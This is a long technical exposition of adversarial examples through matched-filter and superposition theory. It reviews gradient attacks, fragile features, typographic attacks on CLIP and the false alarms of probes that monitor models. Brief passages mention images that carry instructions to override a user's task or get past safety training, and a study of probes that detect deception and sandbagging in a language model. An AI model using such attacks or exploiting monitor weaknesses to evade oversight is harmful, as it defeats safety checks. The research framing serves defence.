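One common limit is on the Euclidean length of δ, which may be at most ε. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the score can then move by at most

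ε‖w‖₂

where ‖w‖₂ is the length of w. The attacker reaches this maximum by making δ a faint copy of the template. Another common limit allows each coordinate to change by at most ε. The best attack then changes every coordinate by the full ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, and moves the score by

ε‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Reversing all the signs lowers the score by the same amount.

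A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If every weight has the same size m, an aligned change of ε to each number moves the score by 150,528 εm. If the attacker instead chooses each sign at random, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is √150,528 εm, or about 388 εm. The aligned change therefore moves the score about 388 times as far as the random one, although both change every number by the same amount.

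This factor is the same for every template under a Euclidean limit, but under a per-coordinate limit it is smaller if the template's weights are unequal. It falls to about 310 if the weights follow a Gaussian distribution, and to 39 if only one weight in a hundred is nonzero.

The attacker gets this advantage from the same sum that makes the filter sensitive. In white noise, an aligned change equal to 1% of the noise level in each number moves the score by 3.9 standard deviations. For a detector with an SNR of 4, that is almost the whole distance between the average background score and the average target score.

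A deep network has no single template, but its gradient gives the template that applies at a particular image. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method computes this gradient, keeps only the signs and multiplies them by ε. A change too small to see altered how GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, classified a photograph.

They also attacked a logistic regression that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, a model for which the method finds the worst possible change exactly. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.25, the model's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. A deeper network trained to recognise all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images.

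Goodfellow and colleagues then tried adversarial training, which adds such images, correctly labelled, to the training data. The deeper network's error rate on altered images fell to 17.9%. Training on random changes of the same size had almost no effect and left the error rate at 86.2%. This fits the argument about cancellation, since random changes hardly ever point along the template, and the network learns little from them about changes that do.

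### The best filter can be the most fragile

A detector with a higher SNR can be easier to fool. Suppose a target shifts two numbers by s = (1, 0.1), and their background noise is uncorrelated, with variances of 1 and 0.0001. The second number shifts by only 0.1, but its noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, so it is much better evidence than the first. We can compare the white-noise filter w = s with the whitened filter w = Σ⁻¹s, setting each threshold halfway between the average background and target scores.

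| | White-noise filter | Whitened filter |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | (1, 0.1) | (1, 1000) |
| SNR | 1.0 | 10 |
| Targets missed | 31% | 1 in 4 million |
| Distance from the average target to the boundary | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Targets missed after the worst change of length 0.1 | 34% | nearly all |

The boundary is the set of inputs that score exactly at the threshold. For the whitened filter, it lies only 0.05 from the average target, and the shortest way to cross it is to lower the second number. Noise would have to fall five standard deviations from its mean to do this by chance. But the limit on an attacker's changes is usually set in the units of the input, in which 0.05 is a small change.

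The distance from the average target to a halfway boundary is

½‖s‖₂ cos φ

where φ is the ordinary angle between w and s. The SNR depends instead on the mismatch angle, which is measured after whitening. An ordinary cosine was a poor guide to how well a probe works on new data, but it is the right measure of how well a linear detector withstands a Euclidean attack. The white-noise filter has φ = 0, so its boundary is as far from the average target as a halfway boundary can be. For the whitened filter φ is 84°, even though its mismatch angle is zero.

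### Boundary tilting

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* attributes adversarial examples mainly to the large number of input dimensions. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that more dimensions increase the score as well as the attacker's effect on it, so the ratio between them stays the same. To test this, they enlarged images of 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 and trained a linear classifier on each version. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%, and an attacker had to change each pixel by about 0.16 to make either one misclassify 99% of the digits.

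For a signal of fixed strength, Tanay and Griffin are right. If the template is a copy of the signal, an attacker has to remove half the signal to reach the halfway boundary, and half of a visible signal is usually visible. Extra dimensions matter when they let a detector use a fainter signal. With 150,528 numbers in white noise, a signal of about 1% of the noise level in each number gives an SNR of 4, and the attacker needs to change each number by only about 0.5% of the noise level.

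They also showed that linearity alone is not enough to produce adversarial examples, by constructing a case in which a linear classifier has none. The left half of each image was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. The trained template had no weight on the left half and even weight across the right half. Moving a black image along the template to the decision boundary turned its right half grey, and a person would also place such an image between the two classes.

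Tanay and Griffin instead attribute adversarial examples to the angle φ between the template and the difference of means. If the data hardly vary in some direction, the boundary can tilt a long way towards it with almost no effect on how ordinary inputs are classified. In one of their calculations, the variance is 1 in one direction and one millionth in another. Tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes the classification of only 0.2% of inputs. If the classes differ only in the first direction, the same tilt reduces the distance from the class means to the boundary to about a sixth.

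A matched filter tilts toward low-variance directions because they contain little noise, and the gain in SNR can justify the tilt. Tanay and Griffin acknowledged that the most accurate classifier may be tilted, but they suspected that deep networks tilt further than accuracy requires because they overfit, learning accidents of the training images. Their evidence came from linear classifiers trained on the digits. With a strong penalty on large weights, the template was about 4° from the difference of means, and with a weak one it was about 83° away. Errors on new images were lowest at an intermediate angle, and tilting further made the classifier less accurate and easier to fool.

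Whitening the images before training produced a more extreme result. The classifier made only 1.5% errors on new digits, but changes with a length of about 10⁻¹⁸ could fool it. This was partly a numerical artefact, because whitening had magnified rounding errors in directions where the images did not vary. Setting a minimum variance would have prevented this. Unlike Lee and colleagues' fully whitened probes, the classifier performed well on new data, so its accuracy did not reveal the problem.

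### Weak features that add up

A template can be fragile even without overfitting. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) shows this with a simple classification problem with unlimited data. Each input has a label y of +1 or −1. One feature equals y 95% of the time and −y the rest of the time. Another d features are each Gaussian with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small, so each of them alone is only weakly correlated with the label.

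Suppose d is 10,000 and η is 0.03. The average of the weak features has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign gives the correct label 99.9% of the time. An attacker who may change each feature by 0.06, or 6% of its standard deviation, can shift the mean to −0.03y, which reduces the accuracy to 0.1%. The single strong feature is right only 95% of the time, but because it is always +1 or −1, no change smaller than 1 can reverse its sign.

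The averaging classifier is the matched filter for the weak features. As in the example with two numbers, its signal is large relative to the noise but small relative to the attacker's budget. Tsipras and colleagues prove that, in this model, any classifier with at least 99% accuracy on ordinary inputs has at most 19% accuracy under attack. They also prove that ordinary training produces a linear classifier that is over 99% accurate on ordinary inputs but fails almost completely under attack, while adversarial training produces one that is 95% accurate both on ordinary inputs and under attack.

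*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the attacks in this model do not create proper adversarial examples. It considers a simplified version with one Gaussian feature, and an input with label +1 whose strong feature happens to be −1. After the attacker reverses the Gaussian feature too, both features indicate −1, and even an ideal classifier should change its answer. The objection matters for photographs, where we normally assume the correct label stays the same because a person sees no difference.

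Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested whether real images also contain features that are useful but fragile. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it still does so after the worst permitted change to the input. Their main experiment had four steps:

1. They trained an ordinary network on correctly labelled images.
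2. They altered each training image slightly so that this network assigned it to another class, for instance a dog to "cat".
3. They relabelled the altered image with the new class. To a person, the new training set looked entirely mislabelled.
4. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

If the alterations were meaningless, the new network should have learned nothing of use. Instead, it classified many ordinary images correctly.

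| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Nine groups of ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would be right about 10% of the time. In the second row, a small part of the accuracy may come from visible features, because the alterations can shift those slightly too. That can't explain the accuracy in the third row, where every dog received the same wrong label, so a network that used the visible features would have got ordinary dogs wrong.

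This is strong evidence against overfitting as the general explanation, because accidents of one training set would not help classify new images. It also helps explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. Networks trained on similar data learn similar fragile features, so a change aligned with one network's template is partly aligned with the other's. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images, and the original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that learned most from those images.

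Ilyas and colleagues' theoretical model has two Gaussian classes with means μ and −μ and the same covariance Σ. The best classifier takes the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ, which is the output of the matched filter. They attribute its vulnerability to a mismatch in how distance is measured. The filter measures a change relative to the background variation, while the limit on the attacker's change is set in the units of the input. For a given total variance, the vulnerability is smallest when the background varies equally in all directions, so that whitening does not change the filter's direction.

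In Tanay and Griffin's account and the two later ones, a fragile template gives large weights to directions in which a small change has a large effect. The accounts differ on what the template gains from those weights. Tanay and Griffin suspected that deep networks gain little or nothing, but the relabelling experiment shows that some of the fragile directions contain real information about the class.

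Networks can also be fragile for reasons other than useful features. Ilyas and colleagues mention that another researcher built adversarial examples that avoid such features, and a new network trained on them learned nothing useful. Networks with random weights can be fragile too, although they have learned no features. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes proofs that many random networks with d inputs have adversarial examples at a distance of about ‖x‖₂/√d from an input x, up to logarithmic factors. The square root can be explained with a single random template w. Its score on an unrelated input x is typically about ‖w‖₂‖x‖₂/√d, and a change of length ‖x‖₂/√d along w cancels that score. For the colour image above, this is about 1/388 of the image's length.

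The linear explanation assumes that one template applies all the way from an image to its adversarial example. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this by counting the linear regions along that path and found significantly more than in a random direction, so the template changes repeatedly. An attack can still work if the template at the original image points in a useful direction, and the high success rates of the fast gradient sign method suggest that it often does. Overlap among a network's many templates may create further directions of attack.

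### What adversarially trained networks look for

If ordinary networks use fragile features, adversarial training should reduce the weight they give those features. The change is visible in the gradients, which Tsipras and colleagues found look like noise in ordinary networks but follow edges and other visible parts of the object in adversarially trained ones.

They also made much larger changes to images than those used in training, following the gradient at each step. The result looked like a noisy version of the original image for an ordinary network, but often looked like an object of another class for an adversarially trained one. An attack on an adversarially trained network therefore has to add part of the pattern that a person would recognise.

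The Gaussian model gives a reason for this. Ilyas and colleagues prove that adversarial training learns the correct means but blends the covariance with a multiple of the identity matrix, which gets more weight as the attacker's budget grows. This turns the template away from Σ⁻¹s and back towards the difference of means. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) had conjectured much the same in Tanay and Griffin's terms, that adversarial training removes the tilt towards directions in which the data hardly vary.

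Reducing the tilt can greatly lower the SNR. In the example with two numbers, adding 0.01 to both variances before inverting the covariance doubles the distance to the boundary, from 0.05 to 0.10, but lowers the SNR from 10 to 2. The same blending helped Lee and colleagues' probes, where some of the small variances were illusory. In this example the small variances are real, so blending makes the filter lose good evidence.

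Image networks still pay a price of this kind. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, examined 186 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests them with a standard set of four attacks. The most robust network for each of two datasets had these results:

| | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change per colour value, on a scale of 0 to 255 | 4 | 8 |
| Accuracy on ordinary images | 78.8% | 93.6% |
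| Accuracy under attack | 62.1% | 75.3% |
| Best network without adversarial training, on ordinary images | 91.0% | 99.5% |

Part of the difference on ordinary images is due to the better designs of the best ordinary networks. When Bunzel compared each of the 30 robust ImageNet networks with an ordinary one of the same design, the robust ones were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate. The newest network on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so more recent ones may do better. But the accuracies under attack are upper limits, because a stronger attack could find adversarial examples that these four attacks missed.

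Larger networks and datasets seem to help somewhat. Zimmerli (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 vision models and found that a tenfold increase in training data lowered the success rate of attacks by 3.2% on average, and a tenfold increase in model size lowered it by 13.4%. The attacks included random changes, masks and altered styles, but none were aligned with the network's gradient, so the results are weak evidence about the worst case.

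Researchers disagree about whether an accurate network must be fragile. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification. Images of different classes that lie very close together are too rare to appear in standard test sets, so a boundary can lie far from every image in those sets. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reviews proofs that adversarial examples are inevitable for any imperfect classifier if the data are spread out in certain ways, and proofs that they are avoidable if each class occupies a small enough region. Even if a robust and accurate classifier exists, training may not find it.

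Networks also assign far too many inputs to each class. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, started from random noise and followed the gradient until a network assigned the image to a chosen class with over 90% confidence. They then used the covariance of many such images to estimate how many dimensions they filled. For an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, these images filled about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, whereas real photographs of a class filled only about 10.

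We should expect a template matcher to have adversarial examples, because the condition w·x > t restricts an input in only one direction and leaves it free in all the others. To recognise cats as people do, a detector would also have to reject images that contain the template but also contain much that doesn't belong to a cat.

Across 18 networks, Salvatore and colleagues found that the more robust ones accepted images from fewer dimensions. Even the most robust accepted images from about 250 dimensions, and only a few classes, such as horse, dog and deer, produced images that a person could recognise. They conclude that the excess dimensions cause the fragility, and they derive this causal link in a simplified geometric model. However, the correlation across networks is also consistent with adversarial training reducing both the number of dimensions and the fragility at once.

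### Written words that match an object's detector

An input can also match a template through something large and plainly visible. The best-known examples involve CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million images and their captions. CLIP converts images and captions into vectors. Each caption serves as a template when CLIP classifies a photograph: it computes the cosine between the photograph's vector and those of captions such as "a photo of an apple", then picks the caption with the highest value.

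*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021) showed how easily writing can mislead this comparison. CLIP classified an apple with a handwritten "iPod" note on it as an iPod. Drawings and symbols can also mislead it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*, dollar signs added to a picture of a poodle activated a finance neuron, and CLIP classified the dog as a piggy bank.

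OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* attributes the weakness to abstraction. Some units in CLIP respond to a concept in any form, which helps CLIP recognise an object in a photograph or a sketch but also lets the object's written name trigger the same response. In radar terms, a note bearing that name is an imitation signal, because it reproduces what the template responds to and receives the filter's full gain. An attacker can make one with pen and paper, without knowing the network's weights.

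Unlike the small changes discussed above, a typographic attack is visible to people and does not fool them. Making the network insensitive to small changes in pixels would not address it directly, since the change is large. Captions often repeat words that appear in the picture, so reading helps the network match pictures to captions during training. It becomes misleading only when an operator uses the same matching score to decide which object is present.

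Later work found the weakness in many other models. *SCAM* (2025) compared photographs of real objects with misleading handwritten words, photographs of the same scenes without the words, and versions with the words added digitally. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), which studies such attacks on household robots, reports that the accuracy of the 99 models evaluated in *SCAM* fell by an average of 26%. It also describes research that traced the effect to particular attention heads in the later layers of CLIP's image encoder. Attention heads move information between parts of the image, and these heads pass information about the writing into the vector that CLIP compares with the captions. The weakness persists across model sizes.

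*Dyslexify* (2025) uses this finding to build a defence that locates and suppresses the components responsible, without retraining the model. Such defences are also needed beyond CLIP, because many larger models use its image encoder. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (2025) predicts that models such as LLaVA and InstructBLIP, which answer questions about pictures, will inherit the weakness from the encoder.

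Writing in an image can change which instructions a model follows, as well as how it labels the image. *QuISE* (2026) cites attacks that replaced the user's task with one written in the picture, and others that put harmful requests into images to get past safety training designed for text.

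## Interference between features that share the same dimensions

Fragile templates have so far been explained mostly by the training data, but another possible cause is that the network has too few dimensions. If a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, their directions can't all be at right angles, so activating one feature changes the scores of others. An attacker can then raise a feature's score without supplying much of that feature.

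Researchers call this arrangement superposition, and the overlaps between features cause interference. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* that models normally have fewer dimensions than things to represent. Llama 3 8B chooses among more than 128,000 tokens using a vector of 4,096 numbers, and the image classifier ResNet-18 chooses among 1,000 classes using 512.

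### Features as users of one radio channel

Suppose that feature i is active with strength aᵢ and has direction vᵢ, a vector of length 1. The layer's activation is the sum of all the aᵢvᵢ. Taking its inner product with vⱼ gives the score for feature j:

score_j = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ), summed over all i ≠ j

The first term is the feature's own strength. The rest is interference from the other features, each weighted by its overlap with feature j. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower limit on the root mean square of these overlaps, which is √((d − m)/(m(d − 1))) for d directions in m dimensions. This limit is 0.20 for 100 directions in 20 dimensions, but only 0.015 for 128,000 directions in 4,096.

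The same equation appears in code-division multiple access (CDMA), which lets many phones transmit at once in the same frequency band. Each phone multiplies its bits by its own code, a sequence of +1s and −1s. To recover one phone's bit, the receiver correlates the combined signal with that phone's code. *Capacity of Complexity-Constrained Noise-Free CDMA* writes the result as the intended bit plus the other phones' bits, each multiplied by the overlap between its phone's code and the intended phone's code. Two random codes of 400 symbols typically overlap by about 0.05.

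If two phones' codes overlap by 0.05 and one phone's signal arrives with 20 times the amplitude of the other's, the stronger signal contributes as much to the weaker phone's output as the intended bit does. This is called the near–far problem because the stronger phone is usually closer to the receiver. According to *Providing Higher Throughput for a Single User with M-ary Orthogonal Walsh Codes* (2014), operators responded by adjusting the phones' transmitting power so that the received signals ideally stay within 1 decibel of the intended level. A neural network has no equivalent control, since the input determines how strongly each feature is active. Harmless text that strongly activates an overlapping feature can therefore raise a probe's score without any attacker.

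Receivers can also cancel interference. If two users' codes overlap by ρ, their outputs are y₁ = a₁ + ρa₂ and y₂ = a₂ + ρa₁. Subtracting ρy₂ from y₁ leaves (1 − ρ²)a₁, which doesn't depend on the second user. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026) describes the decorrelating detector of Lupas and Verdú, which does this for all users at once by inverting the matrix of overlaps. A related receiver treats the other users as correlated noise and applies Σ⁻¹, as the matched filter does, so it suppresses the strongest interferers most.

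Cancelling interference completely requires at least as many dimensions as users. If 100 uncorrelated features of equal variance share 20 dimensions, the limits in Shi and colleagues' survey imply that any linear readout leaves at least 80% of their variance unexplained. Superposition is useful only because few features are active at a time and a nonlinear step can remove small amounts of interference.

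For example, three features can share a plane with their directions 120° apart. Each pair of directions has a cosine similarity of −½, so when only one feature is active, the other two have negative scores, which a ReLU sets to zero. The estimated strengths of all three are then correct. But if all three are equally active, their directions cancel and the layer's activation is zero, as if none of them were present.

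### Many small changes in the same direction

Suppose 200 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.05, and an attacker changes the strength of each by 0.1. Each change alone moves the target's score by only 0.005. If the attacker chooses the signs so that all the contributions add up, the score moves by 1.0, as much as if the target's own strength had risen from 0 to 1. With random signs, the score typically moves by √200 × 0.005, or about 0.07. A network that ignores scores below 0.2 would almost always filter out the random changes but not the coordinated ones.

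The attacker's gain from interference depends on what counts as a small change. If no feature may change by more than 0.1, the attacker can move the target's score by 0.1 without interference and by 1.1 with it. But if the limit is on the Euclidean length of the whole change, these overlaps let the attacker move the score only 22% further, because changing the target feature directly is already fairly efficient. Interference is therefore most useful to an attacker who can't change the target itself by much.

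Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, proposed interference between features as an explanation of adversarial examples. Their model is trained to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions, then reconstruct the list using the same weights and a ReLU. Without superposition, the weights from the inputs to the first reconstructed feature are (1, 0, 0, 0, …). With superposition, they are more like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), and each ε lets an attacker change the reconstructed feature through another input.

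Elhage and colleagues allowed each input to be changed by 10% of the average input's length. The model's vulnerability, measured by its reconstruction error, more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. More training data would not necessarily help, because superposition is the best arrangement on average when features are sparse. Elhage and colleagues hesitated to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

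### A classifier whose correct answers are known

Stevinson and colleagues invented a task to test the idea in a classifier. Each input number is evidence for one class, and the correct class is the one with the most total evidence. A linear network compresses the evidence into fewer dimensions than there are classes and computes a score for each class. The researchers could recompute the correct answer after every attack by summing the evidence for each class, and they counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer but not the correct one.

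Let W be the matrix that compresses the input, and let w_s and w_t be the templates for the original class and the class the attacker wants. The second score minus the first has a template of its own, and the best attack of a given length is again a faint copy of it:

Wᵀ(w_t − w_s)

The change to each input number, even one that is evidence for neither class, therefore depends on how its direction in the compressed layer overlaps with the two templates. Suppose that three classes have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1)/√2. The best attack from the first class to the second changes the evidence for the three classes in the proportions −1, +1 and −√2. The largest change is to the evidence for the third class, which is irrelevant to the correct choice between the other two. If the third direction were (1, 1)/√2 instead, the attack would not change the evidence for that class.

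Stevinson and colleagues then searched for attacks with projected gradient descent, which takes repeated gradient steps while staying within the permitted distance. The average cosine between the attacks and the formula was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. For random directions it was zero. In a linear network the formula is the gradient of the difference between the two scores, and the search follows gradients, so close agreement is expected. The results were almost the same with a ReLU added to the output. Square Attack, which uses only the network's scores, reached a cosine of 0.55 on the largest task.

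A better test is to remove the superposition by giving the compressed layer as many dimensions as there are classes. In this case, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. The network learned orthogonal directions and so compared the evidence in the same way as the true rule. Any change to the input that changed its answer therefore also changed the correct answer. Tanay and Griffin's half-black, half-white images had no adversarial examples for a similar reason.

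Accuracy under attack fell to 11.1% when the network had to fit 8 classes into 2 dimensions. A network with 10 classes in 5 dimensions kept an accuracy of 87.2%, so having more classes doesn't explain the drop. These results are good evidence that superposition can cause adversarial examples on its own. Every input number in this task is equally good evidence for its class, so the attacks don't depend on the weak, fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues found in images.

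### Why an attack on one network fools another

The attack formula depends on the directions only through their overlaps. If all the directions in the compressed layer rotate together, the overlaps stay the same, and so does the best change to the input. Two networks can therefore share a weakness even if their activations look completely different, provided they arrange the features in the same relative positions.

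Stevinson and colleagues varied this arrangement through the training data. Classes were active independently in one version and in pairs in another. In a third, they formed a ring in which neighbours tended to be active together. The researchers compared the overlaps in networks started from different random weights and tried each network's attacks on the others.

| Which classes are active together | Similarity of arrangements (6 classes, 2 dimensions) | Attacks that transfer |
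|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.18 | 5% |
| In pairs | 0.47 | 33% |
| Neighbours on a ring | 0.92 | 98% |

Correlated data left the networks fewer ways to arrange the classes, so they tended to learn the same arrangement. Ilyas and colleagues attribute the transfer of attacks to fragile features that networks learn in common. In this task, at least, learning the same features was not enough for most attacks to transfer. Every network used the same evidence to learn the same rule, but only 5% of attacks transferred when the arrangements differed.

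*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) found that attacks on the pixels given to image classifiers often worked on other networks, but attacks that directly altered a network's activations transferred little or not at all. We would expect this if networks share the same arrangement of features but in different orientations, because rotating the activations doesn't alter the best change to the pixels but does rotate the matching change to the activations. Shared fragile features would also explain the result, since they too are properties of the images.

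The similarity between networks may disappear with better training. When Stevinson and colleagues started from a vision transformer pretrained on millions of other photographs, it classified CIFAR-10 almost perfectly, and the order of its class directions varied randomly from run to run. They attribute the earlier similarity to networks confusing the same pairs of classes, such as cats and dogs. If interference between class directions explains most transfer, attacks should transfer poorly between these better networks, but Stevinson and colleagues did not report testing this.

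### Interference in image classifiers

In a second set of experiments, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers to classify photographs, with a narrow bottleneck layer just before the class scores. They used the overlaps between the class templates to predict how an attack would affect the scores of classes other than the original and the target. For instance, an attack that changed the classification from truck to car also lowered the score for horse and raised the score for ship.

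They compared the predictions with the effects of real attacks that changed each colour value by at most 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. On CIFAR-10, the results were:

| | 2 dimensions | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average overlap between class templates | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Correlation between predicted and actual effects | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| Accuracy on ordinary images | 57.6% | 78.2% | 87.5% | 89.1% |
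| Accuracy under attack | 11.5% | 12.9% | 13.4% | 13.8% |

The correlation fell in the same way on three other datasets and with two other network designs. With 100 classes, it fell from 0.61 in 20 dimensions to 0.34 in 100 dimensions.

Part of this trend follows from how they measured it. For small changes, the effect on each class score is the inner product of its template with the movement of the bottleneck activation, so the correlation shows how closely that movement follows w_t − w_s. In two dimensions, the activation has few other directions to move in. If the templates were spread evenly around a circle, even random movements that favoured the target over the original class would give an average correlation of about 0.64. But with ten nearly orthogonal templates, the predicted effects on the other eight classes are all close to zero, so there is little variation to correlate.

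The last row of the table is more of a problem for the theory. Widening the bottleneck from 2 to 10 dimensions reduced the average overlap to a fifth of its earlier value, but attacks still eliminated 85% of the network's correct answers at the widest setting, compared with 80% at the narrowest. The wide network must have weaknesses that don't depend much on overlap between its class templates. These could still come from superposition in earlier layers, which this experiment did not measure. A weaker attack might also reveal a difference that such low accuracies hide.

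Stevinson and colleagues interpret the flat accuracy under attack differently. As the bottleneck widened, accuracy on blurred or noisy images rose from 50.2% to 77.2%, in step with accuracy on ordinary images. They argue that if adversarial examples came from a general lack of capacity, accuracy under attack should have risen too. This is evidence against lack of capacity as the cause, but it is equally strong evidence against interference in the last layer, because that interference also fell as the bottleneck widened.

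They also found signs of interference without a bottleneck. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, reduced the effective number of dimensions in the network's final representation from 29 to 6, while the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. This suggests that ordinary training can pack classes into a few dimensions even when a layer has many more available. The comparison covers the structure of attacks and not their success rate, so it doesn't show that these networks were easier to attack.

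### Whether adversarial training removes superposition

If interference makes networks vulnerable to attacks, training them to resist attacks should reduce the interference. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this on the reconstruction model of Elhage and colleagues, with 100 features in 20 dimensions. They first made the features rarer, which leads the model to represent more of them, and found that its vulnerability increased. The vulnerability dipped once, when the model arranged its features in opposite pairs, so that each interfered with only one other.

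Making features rarer also changes the data, so this experiment alone can't isolate the effect of superposition. Gorton and Lewis therefore kept the data the same and added adversarial examples to the training. The resulting models represented fewer features per dimension and were harder to attack. In one pair of models they compared in detail, the adversarially trained model had half the average interference of the ordinary one. The adversarially trained models were often more robust than their number of features would predict, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

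*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) tested which features adversarial training removes, using a version of the same model with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. Adversarial training removed exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity tested, while ordinary training kept all 100 features at two of those levels. This result links interference to the fragile features described by Ilyas and colleagues, but the experiment's setup made it very likely. The weak features never exceeded 0.2, and the attacker's budget, set at 10% of the average input's length, was roughly 1, which was enough to overwrite any weak feature several times over.

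In real networks, researchers don't know the true features and have to estimate them. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of directions and reconstruct each activation from a few of them. They applied these to versions of ResNet18 trained to withstand attacks of different sizes. With the same number of active directions, the autoencoders reconstructed the more robust networks' activations more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they have no hypothesis for what else could cause it. But robust networks may have less varied activations, which would be easier to reconstruct regardless of how much the features overlap.

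Attacks also activated more of the dictionary. In the last stage of ResNet18, projected gradient descent raised the average number of active directions from 126 to 351, while the simpler fast gradient sign method raised it only to 128. The larger increase fits the idea that an attack makes many small, coordinated changes. However, a dictionary fitted to ordinary images may need more directions to describe any unfamiliar activation.

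Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, obtained conflicting results with a different measure. They also used sparse autoencoders, but estimated an effective number of features from how evenly the activity was spread over the dictionary. Adversarial training raised this number as much as twofold on tasks with two classes and lowered it by up to 60% on tasks with ten. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the number fell by up to half in the early layers and rose as much as fourfold in the later ones. Larger networks were more likely to gain features, which suggests that a network with spare capacity can become robust by adding features instead of losing them.

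Neither measure is conclusive, because both depend on how well a sparse autoencoder recovers a network's features. But Bereska and colleagues' results make it hard to argue that robustness always requires less superposition. Shi and colleagues, who reviewed all these studies except Elimadi's, conclude that it is still unknown whether superposition is necessary for adversarial examples in deep networks, or how often it causes them.

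### What interference explains

Adversarial examples can occur without superposition. Goodfellow and colleagues' logistic regression on 3s and 7s had no hidden layer in which features could share dimensions, yet it was easy to fool. Its use of a single template is enough to explain this vulnerability.

Interference is more helpful for explaining the details of an attack. A gradient shows which change to an image of a truck will make a network classify it as a car, but not why the same change also affects the scores for horses and ships. The overlaps between class templates predict these effects well when the templates are crowded together. They also explain why the transfer of attacks between networks depends on correlations in the training data, even when the networks have learned the same rule. And they explain why a network might have a fragile template even with unlimited data and no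 weak features, since sharing dimensions lets it represent more features than it otherwise could.

Stevinson and colleagues suggest that attacks exploit whichever weakness requires the smallest change to the input, and that superposition may be that weakness mainly in networks short of capacity. Their results on vision transformers are consistent with this. To measure how much superposition contributes to the vulnerability of an ordinary network, researchers would have to reduce it without changing anything else and then repeat the attacks. Gorton and Lewis say they had no way to do this.

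## Why probes fire on harmless text

A probe can also fire on harmless text that nobody has altered to fool it. Radar engineers have a similar problem with clutter, which is echoes from the ground, the sea or rain. Clutter is harder to remove than receiver noise because the echoes are copies of the radar's own pulse. They match the template well, and a stronger pulse strengthens them along with the target's echo. For a monitor of harmful intent, the equivalent of clutter includes crime novels, news reports about poisonings and homework questions about computer security.

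Suppose a developer sets a threshold t on ordinary harmless text and measures all activations from that text's average. For another kind of harmless text, with average activation m and covariance Σ′, Gaussian scores exceed the threshold at the rate

false-alarm rate = Q( (t − w·m) / √(wᵀΣ′w) )

The false alarm rate is higher for harmless text that resembles the template, which makes w·m positive, or whose scores are more spread out. A threshold that gives 1% false alarms on ordinary text gives 37% on harmless text whose average score is two standard deviations higher, and 12% on harmless text with the same average but twice the spread.

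Fitting can produce a template that also matches harmless text. The template can include a confound, the target can coincide with another property throughout the fitting data, or the template can match wording in the prompt instead of the model's behaviour. Even with a good template, the false-alarm rate can rise if the style of the background text changes.

A deception probe's measured performance depends heavily on the background text chosen for the test. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) tested probes on Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from 2024, in scenarios such as concealing insider trading and deliberately doing badly on safety tests. The probes distinguished deceptive responses from honest ones with an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.999. With a threshold that gave 1% false alarms on chat unrelated to deception, the probe caught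 95–99% of deceptive responses.

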